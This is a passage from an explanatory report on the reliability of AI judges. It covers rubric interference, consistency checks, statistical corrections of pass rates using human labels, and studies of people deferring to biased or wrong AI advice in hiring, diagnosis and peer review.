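This growth could occur even if judges became no more lenient about each rule, because a longer list offers more chances for a mismatch. If every rule had a 2% chance of producing one, independently of the others, the rate could rise from 4% with two rules to 68% with 57. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation*, where they measured the change for each criterion. Qwen3-32B scored criteria from 0 to 4, both alone and in a group. The two scores for a criterion differed by an average of 0.20 points in groups of two and 0.36 in groups of eight.

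### Why more runs would not help

Noise could also make a judge contradict itself, since one stray "yes" among 57 separate checks is enough to create a mismatch. Liao and colleagues therefore repeated each kind of verdict to measure how often it changed.

Suppose a judge finds a violation in 20% of runs when it checks the full list at once and in 90% of runs when it checks each rule separately. Two full-list runs then disagree 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the time, and two separate-check runs disagree 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time, for an average of 25%. But a full-list run and a separate-check run disagree 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 74% of the time. Noise accounts for 25 percentage points of this, and presenting the rules together accounts for the other 49.

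In the actual data, repeated runs disagreed at a low and fairly constant rate as the list of rules grew, while the two methods disagreed more. Taking the majority of five runs hardly changed the result. The shift towards leniency is therefore mostly bias rather than noise.

Yu and colleagues found the same stability on HealthBench, a benchmark of chatbots' answers to medical questions. The judges' repeated verdicts matched at least 98% of the time. Yet for only 36% of the conversations did Qwen3-32B give the same verdict on every criterion whether it judged the criteria separately or together. Grouping the criteria did not always make the judges more lenient. In one example with scores from 1 to 5, it raised one score from 3 to 4 and lowered another from 3 to 2. A developer should therefore measure the direction of the effect for each judge and type of rubric before trying to correct it.

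### Finding errors without human labels

The test needs no human labels because the two verdicts contradict each other. If breaking any rule counts as breaking the list, an answer cannot break the rule on regulated advice and also break none of the 57 rules. At least one verdict must be wrong, but the contradiction doesn't show which.

In some cases the verdict from checking a rule alone looks right. One answer told a passenger who had been drinking to take the wheel from her drunker husband. GPT-OSS-120B marked this as encouraging illegal behaviour when it checked that rule alone, but as encouraging safe behaviour when it checked the full list. In other cases the separate verdict looks too strict. Gemma 4 31B marked an answer as failing to prevent imminent harm because it suggested that someone who felt unreal gently trigger their gag reflex. With the full list, it credited the answer for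 offering grounding techniques and recommending professional help.

Rules can also legitimately affect each other. An answer may look too long under "be concise and conversational" alone but reasonable when "be thorough but efficient" is also considered. Liao and colleagues note that courts likewise read a law as a whole, though legal texts usually state which provision takes priority. The leniency is therefore measured against the separate verdicts, which may themselves be too harsh.

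Other checks use the same logic. If a judge prefers answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, at least one of the three comparisons must be wrong. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* tested judges on summaries of news articles and reports that only 0.8–4.1% of sets of three summaries formed such a circle on average, but 33–67% of the articles had at least one. A small rate can affect many articles because each has many sets of three. Eight summaries form 56 sets, so if each set independently had a 2% chance of forming a circle, 68% of articles would have at least one.

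A judge can also contradict itself by scoring A higher than B and then choosing B in a direct comparison, as Wang, Song and colleagues found in *TrustJudge*. A third check is to add a fault to an answer, as in the tests on grant applications. If the score rises, at least one of the two scores is wrong. With a list of rules, the check can be more specific, because an edit that breaks one rule should change the verdict on that rule but not on unrelated ones. Lee, Koh and colleagues (2026) include similar controlled edits in MCJudgeBench, a benchmark that also has a reference label for each requirement.

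Passing these checks doesn't show that a judge is accurate. A judge that always prefers the longer answer will never prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and one that never finds a violation will give the same verdict however long the list of rules is.

### Prompts, training and clearer rules

Liao and colleagues first tried changing the prompt. In the basic version, they asked the judge only whether the answer broke any rule. In the second, they told it to work through the rules one by one before answering, and in the third, they required a written verdict on each rule. The table shows how often the verdict on the whole list differed from the strictest of the separate verdicts.

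| Judge | Basic prompt | Told to check each rule | Written verdict on each rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 75% | 72% | 66% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72% | 66% | 72% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 63% | 51% | 47% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 59% | 58% | 62% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 44% | 38% | 50% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 41% | 40% |

Requiring a written verdict on each rule helped three judges, made two worse and left Gemma unchanged. The verdicts had already changed before the judges combined them, which they did almost perfectly, so faulty addition was not the problem.

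Training worked better. Liao and colleagues rewarded Gemma when its verdict on the full list matched its earlier separate verdicts. This cut the mismatch on new answers from 71% to 38%. The same method made Qwen3-8B much more consistent, but the model then found a violation in almost every answer, which made it of little use as a judge.

Yu and colleagues also trained judges to follow their separate verdicts, and their results show that a judge can become more consistent but less accurate. On HealthBench, Qwen3-8B's agreement between separate and joint verdicts rose from 82% to 87%, but the agreement of its joint verdicts with GPT-4.1, the reference, fell from 77% to 73%. Before training, its joint verdicts had agreed with GPT-4.1 more often than its separate ones did, so the training pulled it towards the verdicts that were less accurate by that standard. For the other three models, the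 joint verdicts agreed with GPT-4.1 slightly more often after training.

The third remedy is to rewrite the rules. Liao and colleagues had one AI agent revise the list while another searched for cases the list left ambiguous. With the two best revisions, 18% and 21% of test answers changed from inconsistent to consistent, and 4% changed the other way. Both revisions added exceptions and an order of priority.

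Rules can be made clearer and still be wrong. One revision puts the user's explicit instructions ahead of the safety and legal rules, but the original Model Spec does not let users override its highest-level rules. Liao and colleagues consider this a valid reading of their simplified list, which had no order of priority, but they stress that people should make such choices. Restoring OpenAI's hierarchy reduced the mismatch for three judges and increased it for two.

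### One call per rule

A developer can avoid interference between rules by sending each one in a separate request. In *RubricEval*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared this method with sending the whole list in a single request, using balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity). GPT-4.1 scored 82% with separate requests and 70% with the whole list, while Qwen2.5-32B scored 77% and 70%.

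The comparison may exaggerate the benefit of checking one rule at a time. Pan and colleagues kept only the rules on which four AI judges had disagreed when reading whole lists, so they selected cases where that method struggles. They also took many of their reference labels from the same judges' verdicts on single rules. Two people checked a sample of 160 labels and agreed with 85% of them, a kappa of 0.70.

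Separate requests cost more, though *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* reports that the cost rises far less than the number of requests. False alarms can be a bigger problem. Suppose 50 independent checks each have a 1% chance of flagging an answer that breaks no rule. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 0.395

The checks would therefore flag about 39% of clean answers. If 50 of 1,000 answers each break one rule, and the check for that rule catches 90% of violations, the system flags about 47 bad answers and 375 clean ones. About one flagged answer in nine breaks a rule. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 1%, each check could wrongly flag only 0.02% of clean answers.

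False alarms are unlikely to be independent. An answer on a sensitive subject may set off several checks at once, so the same number of false alarms would fall on fewer answers. The share of answers with at least one false alarm would then be between 1% and 39%.

Repeating a flagged check may remove few false alarms, because Yu and colleagues' judges nearly always repeated their verdicts. Having a person review the flagged rule is more useful, as is limiting separate requests to the rules where a miss would do the most harm. With ten such rules, the same 1% false-alarm rate would flag about 10% of clean answers. The style rules can share a request, since leniency about warmth does little harm.

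### How well graders agree with people

Human labels are still needed to tell which verdicts are right. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compares AI judges with the majority of human raters on HealthBench, using a separate request for each criterion. GPT-5.6 Luna matched the majority on 70.4% of verdicts, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 76.4% and Gemini 3.8 Flash on 79.6%.

A second AI judge is a poor substitute for these labels. Across the study's nine sets of human judgements, the language models repeated 96% of the errors that Jev, the decision model, made most confidently. If their errors had been independent, they would have repeated about 50%.

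In *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), OpenAI gave its models several policies at once and counted a result as correct only if it matched the reference labels for all of them. OpenAI's internal safety model scored highest, at 52.2%, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 in its reasoning mode. On this strict measure, a judge that was right 94% of the time on each of ten policies would score only 54% if its errors were independent. OpenAI does not report the number of policies, so the accuracy on any single policy is unknown.

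Accuracy also depends on the kind of harm. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* that AI judges were unreliable on advice in regulated fields such as finance, but more reliable on overt harms such as violence. The melatonin answer belongs to the harder group. A single agreement figure for a mixed set of cases could therefore hide poor performance on the rules where judges need the most checking.

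OpenAI's report also uses AI graders to measure how often its models avoid unsafe answers. On requests about non-violent illegal activity, for example, GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.692 and its safeguard version 0.674. The report gives no figure for how often these graders agree with people. Without the graders' sensitivity and specificity, readers cannot tell how far such scores are from the true rates, or correct them with the method in the next section. Self-preference could add error if a grader is related to the model it grades.

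## Correcting a pass rate with a small set of human labels

A company that wants to know how often its chatbot answers correctly can have an AI judge mark thousands of answers as good or bad. The share that the judge passes is the raw pass rate. The true pass rate is the share that human experts would pass, but experts may have time to label only a few hundred answers. Answers with both a human label and an AI verdict form a calibration set, which the company can use to estimate how often the judge errs and correct the raw pass rate.

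### Working back from the raw rate

A judge's passes include good answers that it passes correctly and bad ones that it passes by mistake. The raw rate is therefore

raw rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

raw rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

and solving for the true rate gives

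true rate = (raw rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI judges. Its main example is a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, like the one in the first section. If this judge passes 66% of answers, the true rate is (0.66 + 0.70 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.36/0.60, or 60%. We can check this with 60 good answers and 40 bad ones. The judge passes 54 of the good ones and 12 of the bad ones, which is 66 of the 100.

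This judge's raw pass rate is too high when the true rate is below 75% and too low when it is above, because its two kinds of mistake cancel only at 75%. The differences between systems also shrink. For example, true rates of 60% and 70% become raw rates of 66% and 72%.

### How certain the corrected rate is

The raw rate, the sensitivity and the specificity all come from samples, and the errors in all three carry over into the corrected rate. Lee and colleagues give its approximate variance:

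variance = [raw × (1 − raw)/n + (1 − true)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/b + true² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/g] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

Here n is the number of answers that only the judge has marked, and b and g are the numbers of bad and good answers in the calibration set. Suppose the judge marks 1,000 answers, and experts label another 200, finding 80 bad and 120 good. The three terms in the square brackets are 0.00022, 0.00042 and 0.00027. Their sum, divided by 0.6², is 0.00254, so the standard error is 5.0 percentage points and the 95% interval runs from about 50% to 70%.

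An interval based on the raw rate alone would run from 63% to 69%. It looks much more precise but misses the true rate. When Lee and colleagues simulated this judge, such intervals almost never contained the true rate, except where the judge's mistakes cancelled out. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

Having the judge mark more answers would barely help. Even with an unlimited number, the margin would fall only from 9.9 points to 8.6, because the uncertainty from the 200 labels would remain.

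In this example, the company would do better to ignore the judge. If the 200 labelled answers are a random sample, the experts' labels alone give 60% with a margin of 6.8 points. Lee and colleagues calculate when the correction is better than using the same number of human labels alone, assuming unlimited AI verdicts and a large calibration set. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85%. At 90%, the correction is better only for true pass rates between 17% and 83%. A weaker judge could still save labour if the company reused its calibration set for other systems, but this can give badly wrong results, as the comparison of two systems below shows.

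### Choosing which answers to label

For a fixed number of labels, the variance is lowest when the numbers of good and bad answers are in proportion to

good: true rate × √(sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity))

bad: (1 − true rate) × √(specificity × (1 − specificity))

In the example these are 0.180 and 0.183, so an equal split is nearly ideal. For a system with a true rate of 90%, the best split of 200 labels is 171 good answers and 29 bad ones. With unlimited AI verdicts, that split gives a margin of 7.3 points, compared with 8.9 for an equal split.

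Since nobody knows these quantities in advance, Lee and colleagues start with a pilot of about ten answers of each kind and use it to plan the rest. But planning would gain almost nothing here, because a random sample from the 90% system would already contain about 180 good answers and 20 bad ones, with a margin of 7.4 points. Planning helps more when the calibration set comes from somewhere else and someone has to choose its mix of good and bad answers.

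Labeling extra answers that the judge failed is a quick way to find bad answers, but it distorts the estimated error rates. Suppose experts label 100 answers that the judge passed and 100 that it failed. In the 60% example, about 82 of the passed answers and 18 of the failed ones are good. Sensitivity and specificity both appear to be 0.82, and the formula gives (0.66 + 0.82 − 1)/0.64, or 75%. The same labels give the true rate if the share of good answers in each group is weighted by that group's share of all answers, since 0.66 × 0.82 + 0.34 × 0.18 is again 60%.

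### Adding the average gap

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the raw rate without estimating sensitivity or specificity. With 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one, the estimate is

true rate = judge's average on the large set + average of (human label − AI verdict) on the labelled set

In the example, the experts pass 120 of the 200 labelled answers. The judge passes 132, of which 108 are good and 24 are bad. The average gap is (120 − 132)/200 = −0.06. Adding this to the judge's pass rate of 0.66 gives a corrected rate of 0.60, or 60%.

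The variance has one part for each sample:

variance = raw × (1 − raw)/n + variance of the gap/m

where m is the number of labelled answers. The gap is −1 for the 24 bad answers that the judge passed, +1 for the 12 good ones that it failed and 0 for the other 164. Its variance is 36/200 − 0.06² = 0.1764. The total is 0.2244/1,000 + 0.1764/200 = 0.0011, which gives a margin of 6.5 points.

A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human labels and adjusts how much weight the judge gets:

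true rate = human average on the labelled set + λ × (judge's average on the large set − judge's average on the labelled set)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 ignores the judge. The best λ depends on how well the judge's verdicts predict the human labels. Here it is 0.53, which lowers the margin to 5.6 points. The table compares the methods on the same 200 labels.

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin (points) |
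|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rate | 66% | 2.9 |
| Human labels only | 60% | 6.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 60% | 9.9 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 60% | 6.5 |
| PPI++ | 60% | 5.6 |

About 295 human labels alone would match the PPI++ margin, so the judge's 1,000 verdicts are worth about 95 extra labels.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this order holds in general for large samples. Prediction-powered inference has a lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction unless the judge is perfect, and PPI++ with the best λ does at least as well as either. The gap grows as the judge gets worse, because the Rogan–Gladen correction divides by a number that approaches zero. In the paper's simulations, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++ when the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both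 0.6.

They also tested the methods on 414 to 494 human votes for each of three pairs of chatbots, using 10% of the votes (41 to 49 per pair) as labels. The 90% intervals had average widths of 0.27–0.30 for PPI++, 0.35–0.44 for the original method and 0.76–0.96 for Rogan–Gladen, the widest of which covers almost every possible win rate. The labels alone would have given narrower intervals, about 0.24 to 0.26 wide by the usual formula, so the AI verdicts don't seem to have helped. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, were weak on this task. Their sensitivity and specificity added up to between 1.14 and 1.46, where 1 is no better than guessing.

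Prediction-powered inference also works for marks on a scale, where the gap is the human mark minus the AI mark. If the relationship between human and AI marks is curved, as with some kinds of score compression, Chen and colleagues get narrower intervals by first estimating the average human mark for each AI mark.

### When the labelled answers differ from the rest

The proof assumes that the labelled answers are a random sample of the answers under test. Lee and colleagues point out that companies often label a set of answers once and keep using it while the quality of new answers changes.

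Suppose 80% of the answers in an old calibration set are good, but only 60% of the new ones are. The judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on both sets, and passes 78% of the old answers and 66% of the new ones. In the old set, the human pass rate is 2 percentage points higher than the judge's, so prediction-powered inference adds 2 points to the judge's new pass rate and gives 68%. PPI++ relies more on the old labels and gives about 74%. The Rogan–Gladen correction gives the correct 60%, because it takes only the judge's error rates from the old set, and those have not changed.

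Those rates can change too, for instance if the new questions are harder or the answers longer. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating them separately for groups such as short and long answers, then combining the corrected results. This helps only with differences someone has thought of, and it leaves fewer labels for each group. Labeling a fresh random sample of the new answers avoids the problem for both methods.

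### Comparing two systems

Reusing one system's calibration for another assumes that the judge makes the same mistakes on both. Suppose the first system is the one with a true rate of 60%. The second is truly at 55%, but it writes more persuasively, and the judge passes 95% of its good answers and half of its bad ones. Its raw rate is

0.55 × 0.95 + 0.45 × 0.50 = 0.7475

or 74.8%. Correcting this with the first system's sensitivity and specificity gives (0.7475 − 0.30)/0.60, or 74.6%. The second system now appears to be 14.6 points better, although it is really 5 points worse. Its own error rates would have given (0.7475 − 0.50)/0.45 = 55%.

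The shared correction even made the comparison worse, since the raw gap was only 8.8 points. When two systems share a calibration, the specificity cancels out of the difference:

corrected difference = raw difference / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge is better than guessing but imperfect, applying the same correction to two systems' pass rates enlarges the raw difference between them but never changes its sign. If the judge ranked the systems in the wrong order, the correction keeps that order and makes it look more convincing.

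*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) proposes two checks before trusting a corrected comparison. The first is Youden's J (sensitivity + specificity − 1) for each system, because a low J makes every corrected estimate unstable. The second is the difference in J between the systems, with a confidence interval. If the interval excludes zero, the systems should not share a calibration.

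However, an equal J does not guarantee that one system's calibration will work for another. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70 on one system, and 0.70 and 0.90 on a second, so that J is 0.6 on both. If the second system's true rate is 55%, the judge passes 43% of its answers, and the first system's calibration turns that into an estimate of 22%. Fiedler therefore treats the check as a warning sign and recommends reporting sensitivity and specificity as well.

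His main case uses biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test whose answer key can replace human labels. Gemma 3 12B answered 76.6% of the test questions correctly and Qwen 2.5 7B answered 71.8%, a difference of +4.8 points. Two AI judges read each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. He used a random third of the questions for calibration. The table shows the estimated differences in points, with 95% intervals.

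| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rates | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's calibration for both | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibrations | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, separate calibrations | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

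The raw rates ranked the models in the wrong order, and the shared correction roughly doubled or tripled the apparent gap. The problem was clear in both checks. With Mistral Large as the judge, J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, mainly because the judge passed 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. The task may explain part of this difference, since a model can pick the right option after poor reasoning, and a judge that fails the answer for its reasoning is then counted as wrong.

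Only PPI++ got the order right, but its estimate of the difference was almost three times too large. When a judge is nearly uninformative, PPI++ relies mostly on the calibration answers, and Gemma may have done unusually well on that third of the questions. All the results come from one random split, so another split could give better or worse results.

On mathematics questions, the true difference between the two models was only +0.3 points, and the check on J found no problem. The shared correction still estimated the difference at −8.9 and −5.7 points for the two judges, with intervals that excluded zero, while PPI++ estimated it at −0.9 and −0.8. A company comparing two close systems should therefore label answers from both, although this removes much of the saving from a shared calibration.

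### Judges that pass almost everything

The correction is hardest with a judge that rarely marks anything as a failure. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then had the same models judge whether each piece of feedback was valid. Experts labelled the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid. Most of the judges passed more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

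A judge at those limits has a J of 0.96 + 0.25 − 1 = 0.21. If 92.5% of a system's feedback is valid, the judge passes 94.4% of it, which looks accurate. If only 70% of a much worse system's feedback is valid, the judge passes 89.7%, so a 22.5-point drop in validity lowers the pass rate by less than 5 points.

Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback of any judge, 53.5%, but passed the least valid feedback, 83.8%. This trade-off is a strength for correcting a pass rate because it gives a J of 0.37, well above 0.21, though Jain and colleagues present it as a weakness.

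They compared several ways of estimating each system's share of valid feedback. The worst single judge was off by up to 17.6 points. A majority vote of all 14 judges was off by up to 14.8 points, but much of that error came from missing or misformatted verdicts. Repairing these cut it to 4.8. A "minority veto", which rejected feedback if at least four judges called it invalid, lowered the largest error to 2.8 points. Adding judges could not eliminate the error, because all 14 missed more than a quarter of the invalid feedback.

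Their best method was a regression based on the equation at the start of this section. The 14 systems and 14 judges produce 196 raw pass rates, and the regression finds the 14 true rates, 14 sensitivities and 14 specificities that best fit those pass rates. It also penalises departures from the values that human labels established. Without labels, it was off by up to 15.8 points. With labels for one system it matched the minority veto, and with labels for five its error fell to 1.2 points.

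This result is less impressive than it sounds. Experts labelled roughly 900 to 1,200 pieces of feedback per system, and annotating five of the systems took about 200 hours. The 1.2 is also not directly comparable with the 2.8 for the minority veto, because the 1.2 is an average over six tests, each with one system held out, while the 2.8 is the largest of six errors. Because five of the six systems had true rates between 92.8% and 95.4%, guessing the average of the other five would have been off by only 2.3 points on average. The regression roughly halved that error. It also assumes that each judge errs at the same rates on every system, which was false in the biology case.

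In October 2026, Google published guidance on auditing AI judges, including over-agreeable ones. According to Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, Google advises teams to run a judge repeatedly on the same output, compare it with human experts using a measure that corrects for chance agreement, and use several judges, either one per criterion or at least two different models.

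One judge in the Singapore study passes 96% of valid feedback and catches 25% of invalid feedback. It agrees with the experts 91% of the time, but its kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, is only about 0.24. Norman and colleagues also found that plain agreement overstates how well judges tell good answers from bad. A team cannot use kappa to correct a pass rate, so it should report sensitivity and specificity too.

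Google suggests that agreement between models can help teams notice, without immediate human review, that evaluations are getting worse. This third part needs more caution because models from different developers often make the same mistakes, as Kohli's nine judges did.

### Adding noise to hide a bias

*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) proposes a method that needs no human labels. It limits how far a measured bias can move the reported scores, but doesn't estimate the true scores.

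A counterfactual test, such as reformatting an answer, first measures how far the judge's scores move. The method then pulls all the scores towards a central value and adds random noise. The user chooses a tolerance τ and a failure probability δ, and the method guarantees that a random change of the tested kind will move the reported scores by more than τ with probability at most δ.

This requires the root-mean-square shift after shrinking to be below τ × √(δ/2). With τ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the limit is 0.035. If reformatting moves scores by a root mean square of 0.5 points, the scores have to shrink to about 7% of their original distance from the centre. With a centre of 6, scores of 4 and 8 become 5.86 and 6.14, before any noise.

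The guarantee comes from the shrinking and holds even without noise. The published formula limits the noise because adding noise to two scores tends to push them further apart. Noise can hide a small shift caused by formatting, but it also hides any equally small difference in real quality. Shrinking reduces the shift and the quality difference in the same proportion, so it leaves the ranking exactly as biased as before.

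In tests with four judges on Arena-Hard, the adjusted scores had a 61% to 99% correlation with the original scores. The original scores contain the bias, so a high correlation is not evidence that the method removed it. Feuer and colleagues do not claim that the adjusted scores are accurate, and their guarantee covers only the batch of answers and the kinds of change they tested. The method may still be a useful warning against reading much into small score gaps.

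### Why single verdicts stay wrong

Correcting an average does not correct individual verdicts. In the example with a true pass rate of 60%, the judge passes 66 of every 100 answers, and the correction lowers the rate to 60%. But the judge makes 18 mistakes in those 100 answers, passing 12 bad answers and failing 6 good ones, and the correction does not identify any of them. Similarly, rescaling the scores of grant applications left their ranking unchanged.

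The calibration set can at least show how far to trust a verdict. In this example, 54 of the 66 passed answers are good and 28 of the 34 failed answers are bad, so each verdict is right about 82% of the time. These figures depend on the system as well as the judge. If 95% of a system's answers are good, a judge with the same sensitivity and specificity fails 130 of every 1,000, and only 35 of those are bad, so a failed answer is more likely to be good than bad.

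*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) describes an extreme case of this problem at MagicSchool, whose AI tools serve millions of teachers. Only 0.6% of the flags raised by the company's judges were correct. That share rose to 49% after the company made the rubrics less strict, chose the best model for each of its 21 checks and flagged an output only when every repeated run failed it. The judges also caught every case in an artificial set of very serious failures, but that set doesn't measure how many milder failures they now miss. About half of the flags are still false alarms, so an analyst has to read the flagged outputs before deciding whether the product needs to change.

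## When a person decides with the AI's assessment in view

A person who sees an AI's assessment before deciding may correct its errors or adopt them. They may adopt an error through anchoring, which means staying too close to the first figure or opinion they see, or through automation bias, which means accepting a machine's advice without checking it enough.

### Choosing job candidates with biased advice

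Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested this at the University of Washington with 528 people recruited online. In each round, a participant read a job description and five CVs, and had four minutes to pick three candidates for interview. Four candidates were qualified, and other people had rated their CVs as similar in quality. Two of these four were White, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. Their names and memberships indicated their race or ethnicity. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded rounds in which someone picked him. In the remaining rounds, participants therefore chose two candidates from one group and one from the other.

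Participants first chose without AI, then completed three rounds with recommendations: neutral, moderately biased and severely biased. The researchers simulated these recommendations. Aylin Caliskan, the senior author, explains in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) that real hiring data are almost impossible to get. The researchers had measured preferences in three language models, and the moderately biased recommendations were either based on those preferences or reversed them. The severely biased recommendations always favoured one group.

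The table shows how often the AI favoured the White candidates and how often people then picked two White candidates and one other, as estimated from 1,526 rounds.

| Recommendations | High-status jobs: AI | High-status jobs: people | Low-status jobs: AI | Low-status jobs: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Neutral | 50.0% | 48.8% | 50.0% | 53.7% |
| Moderate bias for White candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
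| Moderate bias against them | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
| Severe bias for White candidates | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
| Severe bias against them | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

People's choices did not differ reliably between no advice and neutral advice. When the advice was biased, their choices were almost as biased as the AI's, in either direction. Participants who rated the advice as low quality were only partly protected. They were still 44.6% less likely to favour White candidates for high-status jobs when the AI severely favoured the other candidates.

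However, the experiment made it easy to follow the AI. The four qualified candidates were about equally good, so a participant could reasonably use the advice to break a tie. Choosing both recommended candidates and any third one was enough to count as favouring their group. The 90% figure therefore shows that a bias can pass through a human check when candidates are close, even if each choice looks reasonable, but not that people would choose a weak candidate over a strong one because an AI told them to.

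Wilson and colleagues also had some participants take a test of unconscious associations between race and status before choosing. Taking the test seemed to increase choices that went against stereotypes by about 13%, but none of the direct comparisons was statistically significant. The type of AI may matter too. In *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring* (2022), people followed some accurate models less than others, which made their decisions less biased but also less accurate.

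### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Medical cases have correct answers, so researchers can use them to test whether people reject wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in using AI critically. They diagnosed six written cases, with the option to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases for one group and no errors for the other.

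The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases when all the advice was error-free and 76.1% when the advice on three of the six cases contained errors. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with error-free advice, the second group's accuracy on the other three was about 2 × 76.1 − 90.5 = 62%. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. If the rest did as well as the group with error-free advice, those who consulted it correctly diagnosed roughly half of the cases with flawed advice. Training therefore didn't prevent errors in the advice from doing serious harm, but many doctors resisted the wrong advice. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether ChatGPT helped or harmed overall.

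Experience only partly protects people from an AI's errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions had all been correct, which may have made the radiologists more likely to trust the later wrong ones.

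AI advice can also stop people from admitting that they are unsure. In an experiment from *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants with no financial incentive declined to judge 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% of the time with it. Paying for accuracy raised the rate with advice only to 7%. But across several experiments, payment made people more likely to override the AI and more accurate when they had its advice.

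In some studies, people checked the AI's assessments much better. In an experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, described below, radiologists who saw a single wrong diagnosis from GPT-4 gave a different diagnosis about 70% of the time. Two expert readers at the "la Caixa" Foundation overruled more than a third of the AI's proposed rejections. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, found no detectable difference between the clinical notes of doctors with and without a chatbot's assessment. This suggests that the doctors did not simply copy the chatbot, but it doesn't show that they caught its mistakes.

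### AI-assisted reviews at ICLR 2024

In most of these studies, no real decision depended on the participants' answers. Latona, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Review Lottery*, studied real decisions, using all 28,028 reviews of the 7,404 papers submitted to ICLR in 2024. They used GPTZero, a commercial detector, to classify each review as human or AI-assisted. After correcting for false alarms, they estimated that reviewers wrote at least 15.8% of the reviews with AI help.

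They then compared AI-assisted and human reviews of the same paper. The AI-assisted reviews gave scores 0.14 points higher on average, with a 95% interval from 0.08 to 0.19. To study acceptance, they matched each paper that had exactly one AI-assisted review to a similar paper with only human reviews, the same number of reviews, and identical scores from all but one reviewer. Across 2,580 pairs, papers with an AI-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted. The difference was 4.9 percentage points for borderline papers.

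Comparing reviews of the same paper rules out the paper's quality as an explanation for the 0.14 points, but not differences between the reviewers, who chose whether to use AI. A reviewer who is short of time or unfamiliar with the topic might be both more generous and more likely to ask for help. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) cites an estimate that AI-modified text was more common in reviews whose writers reported lower confidence, which makes this a serious possibility. Only random assignment of AI help could separate its effect from these differences.

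The detector also doesn't show how reviewers used AI. Some may have used AI only to correct their English, and others may have copied its whole review. The 0.14-point gap therefore doesn't measure how far people move towards an AI's score. Classification errors probably make the gap look smaller than it is, because some reviews in each group belong in the other.

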